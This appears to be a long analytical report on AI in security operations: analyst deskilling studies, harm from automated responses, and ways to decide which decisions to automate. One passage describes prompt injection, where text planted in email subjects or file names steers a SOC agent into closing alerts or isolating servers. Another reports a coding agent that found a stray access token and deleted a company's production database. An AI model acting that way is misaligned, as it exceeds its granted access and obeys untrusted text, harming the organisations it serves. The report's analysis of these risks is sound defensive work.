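The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on.

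The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after the change. The same 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years' experience, did the examinations in both periods. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.0089), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

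However, the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Nobody recorded the reason for 37% of the examinations, or how long the doctors spent looking in any of them.

Two other results in the study suggest caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier rate without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks useful in trials partly because it has made doctors worse without it. The fall in detection without AI was also uneven. It was 15.1 points among the five female doctors but only 2.9 among the 14 men, and the men's drop was small enough to be chance. A few doctors, or the patients they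 happened to see, could account for much of the overall result.

The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the main measure. The rate of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also reports critics' objection that neither number fell significantly, but these details make the objection weaker than it sounds.

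A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
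|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues proposed that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and three months seems a short time to lose skills practised for decades.

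The Norwegian result is not fully reassuring either. AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors while they used it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The less experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came an average of about 17 months after those in the first. They might have improved over that time anyway, so an unchanged score could mean they learned less than they would have without AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

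For a SOC, the Polish result suggests that analysts may do worse when the agent breaks down, and the Norwegian result suggests that they may recover. But a doctor using AI in colonoscopy still holds the instrument and examines the whole bowel. An agent that gathers the evidence and closes the alert takes away far more practice, and few analysts regularly work without it. Their skills could fade more than the doctors' did, though nobody has measured this.

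### Do beginners learn less?

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on beginners, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, and gave each up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

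The AI group scored 4.15 marks lower out of 27, a gap of about 15% (Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives it as 17%). They were not significantly faster. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it did not, and the AI group therefore learned less despite completing more of the work. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find and explain a fault. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by running into more errors and fixing them.

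They also watched recordings of how the AI group worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
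| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so more able or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The randomised comparison shows only that having the assistant reduced learning on average. Judging by the table, the likely reason is that many people let it do their thinking.

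Software engineer Sean Goedecke objects in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that half the AI users spent most of their time retyping code the assistant had written, and that the rest were about 25% faster than the group without AI. The assistant also used GPT-4o, which was an old model by then. Goedecke argues that someone who learns 75% as much from each task but completes twice as many will learn 50% more overall. The participants also had no reason to study, since they were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could.

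The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in half an hour, not what they would know after a year. But the mechanism probably applies to triage. Working out why a search failed teaches an analyst about the logs, much as fixing an error teaches a programmer about the code. The volume argument applies less well, because an agent that closes alerts the analyst never sees leaves the analyst fewer cases to learn from, however fast it works.

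Analysts could also question an agent's report until they understood it, as the two highest scorers did with their code. In Banstola and colleagues' records, analysts asked the companion for an explanation on one ticket out of 108 and for raw evidence on six, though they could also read its steps on the screen and already knew the job. A beginner who asked so little would be working much like the programmers who delegated everything.

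In other subjects too, it matters whether the learner or the AI does the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor that could help with practice problems raised scores on those problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practising empathy had to write their own responses while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect.

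### Evidence from hacking contests

Security contests come closer to SOC work, but so far their results don't separate participants' skill from the help they get from tools. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of data from a student contest run by CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security institute. They report a 43-point gap in improvement rates between participants who competed before AI became common and those who competed after. In 2026, the median time to solve a first hard challenge was five minutes.

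CyLab considers AI-assisted problem solving the most plausible main cause. That seems likely, since some participants in 2026 even sent automated agents against the contest's systems. But participation also grew over the period, so the later participants may have been different kinds of students. And when a participant's AI solves a hard challenge in five minutes, the result doesn't show what the participant could have done alone.

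The security training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in another contest. AI helped experienced teams most, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that some weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI because they couldn't direct the agent out of loops. This suggests that people need security skills to use agents well, though Hack The Box has a commercial interest in that finding. The comparison doesn't show that the agents eroded anyone's skills.

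One way to separate a person's skill from the tool's contribution is to compare contests that allow AI with supervised ones that ban it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, made this comparison for 10,419 competitive programmers by linking their online practice records to entry lists for two in-person competitions. Yao argues that programmers who use AI to support practice can produce the same work as those who use it to replace practice, while differing in skill. The qualifying rounds for the supervised competitions appear to favour those who use AI to support practice. Most SOCs see only analysts' assisted work, which could hide a similar difference in skill.

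### The case for letting the old apprenticeship go

Routine triage may never have been a very good way to learn. Junior analysts get plenty of practice but often little of the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. From hundreds of false alarms, they can learn to dismiss alerts as well as to understand them. In a study by Moosmann and colleagues, operators judged most alarms correctly but could rarely justify their decisions. An AI that explains every case and answers questions at any hour could teach junior analysts better than a busy senior colleague does.

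Some evidence on this question comes from medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with and without AI. Those trained with AI did better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Vendors say the same is happening in SOCs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say*, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI describes "tier-1.5" analysts who audit AI investigations from their first day and get promoted sooner. Patricia Titus, a security chief at the email-security company Abnormal AI, says newcomers learn the basics much faster by taking apart an AI's investigations. Many analysts would welcome the change, since 73% said in a 2025 survey by Abnormal AI that manual or reactive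 tasks were stalling their careers.

Some old skills may also stop mattering. Few analysts today could search a day's logs without a SIEM, and few SOCs worry about it. Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC* quotes a Gartner forecast that security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028. If agents become better than people at triage, analysts could spend their time better writing detection rules or hunting for intruders than practising triage by hand. Goedecke similarly argues that employers pay programmers to deliver working software, not to learn.

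This is a good argument against preserving every task that juniors used to do, but a less convincing reason to stop teaching investigation. Gerhard Kessel, a security professional, calls the old path a "collapsing apprenticeship model" in *Why This is the Year Roles Start to Re-Platform* and expects new entrants to supervise models and check their outputs instead. But checking an investigation requires knowing what a good one looks like, and analysts used to learn that from routine cases. Newcomers could learn it by dissecting the AI's work, as Titus suggests, if the SOC gives them time and someone tells them when they are wrong.

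Titus's own team shows how AI could improve analysts' career progression while reducing the number of entry-level jobs. After deploying AI, the team no longer needed to hire five permanent Tier 1 analysts. Existing staff moved up to harder investigations, and university interns took over the remaining basic work alongside the AI. Titus opposes abolishing Tier 1 because somebody has to do the work if the AI fails. Nobody has published a comparison of the interns' skills with those of analysts who learned without AI.

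### What a decisive study would measure

A good study would recruit new analysts in several SOCs and randomly assign them to three groups for about a year. The first group would investigate by hand. The second would review an agent's finished reports, and the third would have to record their own verdicts before seeing the agent's. Every few months, all three groups would investigate the same kinds of cases without AI.

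*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a small version of this design using logic puzzles. Participants took a test without AI, practised with help available on request, then took another test without AI. Those who had asked for help did worse on the second test. People also asked more often when help was easy to get, which matters for a SOC whose agent investigates every alert without being asked.

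The test would need known answers and plenty of real attacks, including types the analysts had not seen at work. It should record missed attacks, false alarms and the evidence each person looked for. Analysts should also review some AI reports with planted mistakes, because a SOC needs people who can supervise the agent even if they seldom work without it. A cyber range, a simulated network for training, would be a suitable place for the test. Mulders, Pernul and Allodi have worked with a commercial SOC to improve a cyber range exercise for Tier 1 analysts.

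The researchers would have to enforce the ban on AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings.

Researchers need a separate comparison for experienced analysts, in which each person works for some months with the agent and some without it, in random order. Testing them on their first day without the agent and again a few weeks later would show whether a drop in performance was lost skill or the kind of temporary lapse that Pedersen and colleagues suspect. The loss of teachers would take longer to measure, because researchers would have to follow whole SOCs for years, recording how long new analysts take to become competent and how many staff could take a case like the São Paulo login from alert to containment with the agent switched off.

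## What happens when an automatic response is wrong?

An analyst can correct a wrong verdict, but the software may already have acted on it. The harm depends on what the software did, how widely it acted and whether anyone can reverse it. One accountant might lose email for ten minutes, or thousands of machines might stop working. Waiting for a person to approve each action is also risky, because an attack can spread in the meantime. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine to a second.

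### Four common actions

The playbook for the São Paulo login blocks an address and disables an account. SOCs also automatically delete files that look malicious and isolate machines, which cuts them off from everything except the security tool.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | How far it spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Customers, suppliers or staff can't connect | To everyone who shares the address, sometimes a whole office | Remove the block |
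| Lock an account | One person can't work, or a program that uses the account stops | Usually one account, but more if a shared system depends on it | Unlock it, then restart whatever failed |
| Isolate a machine | A laptop's user loses the network, or a server's users lose the service | From one person to the whole company | Reconnect it from the security console |
| Delete a file | A program or document disappears | To every machine where the same rule finds a match | Restore it from quarantine or a backup, if there is a copy |

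The harm depends heavily on the target and the timing. Locking an accountant's user account matters little on an ordinary evening, but on payroll morning it could delay everyone's wages. If the playbook locks an account that a backup program uses, the backups will stop, and it may be days before anyone notices.

Unlocking an account takes a minute once someone knows that the security software locked it, but finding that out can take much longer. For example, a supplier whose address the firewall has blocked sees only a page that won't load, and may assume the website is down.

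Mistakes are also common when real attacks are rare. A playbook that acted on every alert at Axelsson's example site would make about 50 mistakes for each correct action.

### Defender deletes shortcuts, January 2023

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product, has an optional rule against malicious macros, which are small programs inside Office documents. In block mode the rule blocks what it detects, and in audit mode it only records what it would have blocked.

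On 13 January 2023, a faulty update to Defender's detection data made this rule match harmless files. Most were shortcuts, the icons people click to open programs, and Defender deleted them. According to Microsoft's account in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), the fault affected only customers who had the rule in block mode and had received one of four builds of the update. They had agreed to let the software act against macros and had little reason to expect it to remove their Start menu links.

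Losing a shortcut does little damage because it only points to a program, but restoring shortcuts across a whole company was harder. Microsoft's corrected build only stopped the deletions, so Microsoft wrote a script that recreated the shortcuts for many, though not all, of the affected programs. Administrators could add the missing programs to the script or repair each application by hand. Users then had to log out and back in, and some had to run a second tool again to recover their taskbar icons. By 23 January, ten days after the deletions, the script was on version 5.0.

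Microsoft had also advised customers to switch the rule to audit mode until the fix arrived. This prevented more deletions but left customers without the rule's protection against real macro attacks. Any customer who never switched it back stayed exposed. Before the Target breach, most of FireEye's customers had likewise turned off automatic deletion.

### A CrowdStrike update crashes Windows, July 2024

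The CrowdStrike outage did far more damage, but it was caused by a faulty update, not an automatic response to a suspected threat. It is still relevant because automatic response relies on the same kind of software, which has deep access to each machine and receives instructions from one central point.

CrowdStrike's EDR program, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows. From there it can see every program that starts and block malicious ones, but a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a template the company added in February 2024 to detect a new type of attack. The template defined 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

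The mismatch did no harm at first because the tests and the early updates accepted any value for input 21, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, a new update required a specific value for that input. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved the update because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 inputs. When sensors tried to read the missing input, they went past the end of the list in memory and Windows crashed.

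CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes it reached more than 8 million Windows systems and sent them into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that were already crashing had to be repaired by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

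CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was of a different type, meant for reacting quickly to new attacks, and had neither safeguard. Four earlier updates using the same template had worked, which added to the company's confidence. CrowdStrike has since started releasing updates of this type in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

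With staged release, machines at the back of the queue wait longer for protection against a new attack, but engineers get a chance to stop a bad update after it has crashed a few thousand machines. An automatic response that can isolate any computer in a company needs a similar limit, because one wrong rule could otherwise isolate them all.

### Have AI agents caused similar harm?

Searches of news from 2025 and 2026 turned up no well-sourced case in which an AI agent in security operations took a harmful action. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because companies have little reason to publicise them and a wrongly isolated laptop would seldom make the news.

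The nearest case comes from software development. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* relays the account of PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the database. The system did not ask for confirmation, and nothing limited what the token could do. PocketOS restored a partial backup but still had large gaps in its data.

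Crane concluded that a model's written instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that companies need to build the limits into the systems an agent can reach. That is harder in a SOC because a response agent can't contain an attack without permission to disrupt something, whereas a coding agent rarely needs permission to delete a live database.

### Turning the response against its owner

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but SC Magazine UK quotes Hans de Vries of the European Union's cybersecurity agency calling it "an interesting lesson for the bad guys" because one mechanism had started the whole outage. Attackers might try to take over such a mechanism, but they can also do harm by deliberately triggering it.

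Attackers can use an automatic response to cause harm, most simply by provoking a lockout. If a company locks any account after several wrong passwords, an outsider who knows the usernames can lock out the staff without breaking in. Locking out the administrators during a real attack would also slow the defence. Someone who makes hostile traffic appear to come from a supplier's address may get the supplier blocked. Better detection alone won't solve this, because the hostile activity is real and the tool correctly flags it.

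Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Much of the text a SOC agent processes comes from outsiders, including email subjects, file names and the details a browser sends to a website. An attacker could write in one of these fields that the activity is an authorised test, hoping the agent will close the alert, or could try to make the agent isolate an important server. A rule-based playbook would not treat such text as an instruction, but a language model can, because it receives both its instructions and its evidence as text.

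The damage that planted text can do depends on the agent's permissions. Such text could mislead the read-only companion that Banstola and colleagues built, but could not make the companion lock an account. An analyst might still believe the companion's misleading report.

Criminals already use prompt injection against other AI tools. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations to produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed to SOC staff, but participants kept raising it.

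Attackers can also take over a trusted tool directly. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes how thieves used an employee's infected computer and one of the company's AI tools to gain control of two engineers' devices. One device had a permission they later used to steal more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. The article doesn't indicate that the tool did security work, but a response agent would be at least as useful to an intruder because it can already reach many machines. In *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, Columbus (2026) therefore suggests that security teams track how quickly they can shut down their own agents.

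### Attackers don't wait for approval

The main argument for automatic action is speed. CrowdStrike defines breakout time as the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Isolating one machine or locking one account may end the attack before breakout, but afterwards the SOC has to find every place the intruder has reached.

*How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the average breakout time CrowdStrike measured for criminal groups fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62, 48 and then 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four among its customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*. Both companies sell faster response and benefit from alarming figures,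 but their averages are close.

If an investigation takes 75 minutes, as in Prophet Security's survey, a typical intruder would reach a second machine well before the analyst finished examining the first.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, studied attacks in which one group breaks in and passes its access to another. The median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The second group may not start work right away. In one of these cases, about 70 minutes passed before it did anything by hand. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

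The 2025 averages may already be out of date. Columbus reports that by October 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of the year as in the first. In July, an AI agent completed a full attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in under 13 minutes. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time altogether because its executives think AI attacks leave too short a gap to measure. They have not agreed on a replacement.

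An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, shows how slowly people can respond to an alarm. In September 2026, attackers broke into its ticketing system and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. The institute took 19 minutes to detect it, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. The volunteers had to gather in person, so a staffed SOC should be much faster. But few small organisations have someone ready to approve an action at 3 a.m., and an automated playbook could have isolated the ticketing server within minutes of detection.

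ReliaQuest claims an average containment time of four minutes with its AI agents, compared with 16 hours without automation. These are the vendor's figures for its own product, and they don't show how many of the automated containments were mistakes.

Fast action also doesn't always stop the attacker. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, security controls blocked an AI agent's first attempt to reach a central server, but the agent tried another route 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes it had taken five scrambled passwords from that server. Blocking one route gains little time against an attacker that can switch so quickly. Isolating the machine the attacker is working from might stop the attack, but it would also do more harm than blocking a route if the response were a mistake.

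Automatic response can't help until something detects the intruder. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Long-running espionage accounted for much of the rise. Cutting containment time from an hour to a minute would make little difference to an attack that had already gone unnoticed for two weeks.

### Is a wrongly locked account a small price?

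SOC staff disagree about whether faster automated responses are worth the mistakes. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is a greater risk than a language model's misjudgement, and said that if the model locks an account by accident, "the admin can unlock it the next day". Another analyst considered automated actions too risky and doubted that they were feasible.

The first analyst works in a company's own SOC and the second for a provider that monitors other companies. This may explain part of their disagreement, though two people are too few to tell. An in-house analyst can often find out who owns an account and apologise for a mistake, whereas a provider that locks out a customer's finance director may lose the contract. An engineer at another provider worried that interrupting legitimate business could harm the provider's reputation and drive customers away.

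The two analysts may also have had different actions in mind. The first is right about an ordinary employee's account in the evening but wrong about the accountant's on payroll morning. We can't infer much from either example about isolating a hospital server or deleting files from every laptop.

Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos described a compromise to PCQuest. During an investigation, software can stop a suspicious process from spreading or prevent a user from opening new sessions. After the São Paulo login, blocking new sessions would keep the intruder from signing in again and let the accountant keep working in Leeds, but it would not remove an intruder who was already reading the mailbox. Bugal also wants a person to be able to interrupt any action that could affect essential systems. If an action finishes in seconds, that ability would be of little use unless the person can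 also reverse the action.

### The 2025 government guidance

In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms with agencies from several other countries. These included the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance*.

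The guidance accepts that SOAR can match the speed of attackers who use automation themselves, but warns that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services by isolating whatever it has flagged. In the version for executives, the Australian Signals Directorate adds that automatic actions must not get in the way of the people handling an incident. For example, a playbook could lock the account a responder is using or wipe a machine before anyone has copied the evidence.

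The agencies recommend getting the SIEM right first and involving more than the security team. Security staff should choose which parts of the response to automate, and engineers should design the automation. Developers should work out how it would affect the company's own software. A developer might know, for example, that the payroll system signs in through an account that looks abandoned. Lawyers or compliance staff should check the legal consequences.

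According to the guidance, an expensive platform may sit unused if staff distrust its automatic responses or lack the skills to maintain them.

The response system itself is hard to protect. The agencies suggest that organisations consider keeping the SIEM in a separate part of the network that accepts only log traffic, which makes the logs harder to tamper with. But they caution that a SOAR platform there may be unable to act. It needs connections to the systems it controls, and an intruder who takes over the platform can use those connections too.

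The guidance calls for regular exercises to check that the SIEM raises the right alerts and that the SOAR platform responds as intended, but it does not estimate the harm each action could do or set out when the benefit justifies the risk. Most of its suggested tests imitate known attacks, so they would show whether a playbook acts when it should. A SOC could first leave the playbook in a recording-only mode, like Defender's audit mode, for a full month to find out whether it would also lock the accountant's account during a normal payroll run.

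## Which decisions should be automated, and which left to people?

Software can reasonably decide alone when a mistake would be easy to undo, or when an attack is so likely or so unlikely that a person's review isn't worth the time. People are most useful when the evidence is mixed and both a missed attack and a needless response would do significant harm. Researchers have proposed three main ways to set the automation boundary, the rule for which decisions software makes alone and which need a person. They can draw it at a stage of the work, score each task, or compare the expected cost of each choice. Comparing expected costs gives the clearest answer for a single alert, but few SOCs know the numbers needed to do it.

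### Should a person always choose the action?

The four-stage model suggests one possible boundary, between analysing information and choosing an action. The main evidence for this boundary is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which combined 18 experiments from aviation, process control and similar fields. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if it covered later stages of a task or did more of the work within a stage.

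Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, which is +1 if more automation always went with a higher result and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

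| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that people with more automation performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Six of the experiments compared automation that only informed people with automation that also chose or carried out an action. In those six, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was stronger, at +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers think choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and they recommend leaving people some part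 in the choice wherever they may have to take over.

The tau of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the study's table, only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown. Tau also measures how consistently performance fell, not how far. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students.

A later experiment found a smaller disadvantage. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, software automatically moved one of the aircraft out of the way. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts. Students whose software acted for them took 12.1 seconds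 longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, but they resolved about as many. The students with highlighting raised more false alarms.

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for the effect. In another exchange, they doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

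Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study did not test a failure of automation. Its software guided operators through procedures, and the fault was a valve that would not close. The guidance kept working, so nobody had to manage without it. The study also did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less in touch with what was happening. But Wickens and colleagues accept that the original meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and that the question remains open in those workplaces, which include SOCs.

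Even if the lumberjack effect holds in SOCs, it does not settle which decisions to leave to people. Closing an alert is an action, so a strict rule that reserves actions for people would require a person to close each of the 1,020 daily alerts at Axelsson's example site. The rule would also treat a spare laptop and the payroll server alike. Parasuraman and colleagues did not intend the stages alone to decide the matter. According to *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, their procedure is to consider first how a level of automation would affect workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

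### Giving each task a score

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, try to combine such considerations in one formula:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

A is the autonomy the software should have, from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully autonomous). C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the software, all from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is 1 − A. Each value of A corresponds to one of five levels, which Mohsin and colleagues adapted from those used for self-driving cars.

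| Level | Score | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing beyond showing the logs |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Acts in defined cases and calls an analyst for exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Handles incidents from start to finish while people audit it |

(A score of 0.65 or 0.85 falls between levels.)

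The framework gives sensible ranges for typical tasks, but the formula does not reliably produce them. The ranges are 0.8–1.0 for blocking an address already known to be malicious, 0.4–0.7 for sorting phishing emails with human review, and 0.1–0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

For a complex and dangerous task (C = R = 0.9) and software that analysts trust highly (T = 0.95), equal weights of 0.5 give a score of 1 − (0.45 + 0.45) × 0.05 = 0.955. This is level 4, near-full autonomy for a high-risk task. Changing the weights does not help, because even the largest permitted weights, 1 and 1, give 0.91. When trust is complete (T = 1), the formula gives full autonomy whatever the risk.

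It also fails in the opposite case. If nobody trusts the software but the task is simple and low-risk (C = R = 0.1), equal weights of 0.5 give a score of 0.9, so the untrusted tool would also get level 4.

The high-risk result comes from multiplying risk by distrust, so enough trust can cancel almost any risk. But a tool that is right 95% of the time will be wrong about one server in 20, and analysts' trust in the tool doesn't reduce the damage to that server. Better explanations can also raise trust without making the tool more accurate. Mohsin and colleagues calculate trust from explainability, past performance and certainty. If those three count equally, raising explainability from 0.4 to 1.0 adds 0.2 to trust.

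Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant they built on a GPT model and used in attack exercises on a simulated port, each with four attackers and ten defenders. The defenders checked everything CyberAlly produced at first, then let it handle routine cases. The reported share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes, though the defenders may also have improved with practice. The exercises did not test the formula itself. Nobody has validated its weights, and the paper does not compare it with any other way of setting autonomy.

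The written description of level 2 is more useful than the score. At level 2, software can isolate an ordinary machine but needs approval before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. That rule is based on what would happen if the software were wrong.

### One cut-off based on cost

Costs can also set the boundary directly. Suppose software estimates that an alert has probability p of being malicious. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Closing the alert will cost p·C_FN on average, because closing it is a mistake only if it is real. Escalating it will cost (1 − p)·C_FP. The two are equal at the threshold

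t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

and above that point escalating is cheaper. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when a disease is likely enough to treat, as *The threshold model revisited* explains.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) applied this formula to security alerts. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives t* = 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. An analyst following the rule would escalate an alert even if it was 90% likely to be harmless.

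They tested the threshold on a public collection of network records, using probabilities from two standard classifiers. They first adjusted the probabilities to match how often records with each score were attacks. For comparison, they escalated records when the unadjusted score reached 0.5, a common default, or 0.7, chosen to represent an analyst who acts only on high scores.

| Classifier | Escalates at | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
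|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.09, adjusted | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 0.09, adjusted | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based threshold cut the total cost by 83% for one classifier and 93% for the other, compared with the default threshold. Only the threshold changed, so a SOC with a good detector could still lose a great deal by setting the wrong one.

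The simulation had no human participants. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe the three rules as three interfaces, but they assumed how analysts would respond to each one. The results show what happens if analysts follow a rule, but not whether a better display would persuade them to follow it. A study with 25 students and 15 practitioners is still being planned.

The test data were also unlike a SOC's queue. One classifier missed 32,490 attacks, so the data contained at least that many, which means that roughly 60% or more of what logistic regression escalated at the 0.09 threshold was real. In a queue where only 2% of alerts are real, false alarms would take up a much larger share of the analysts' time.

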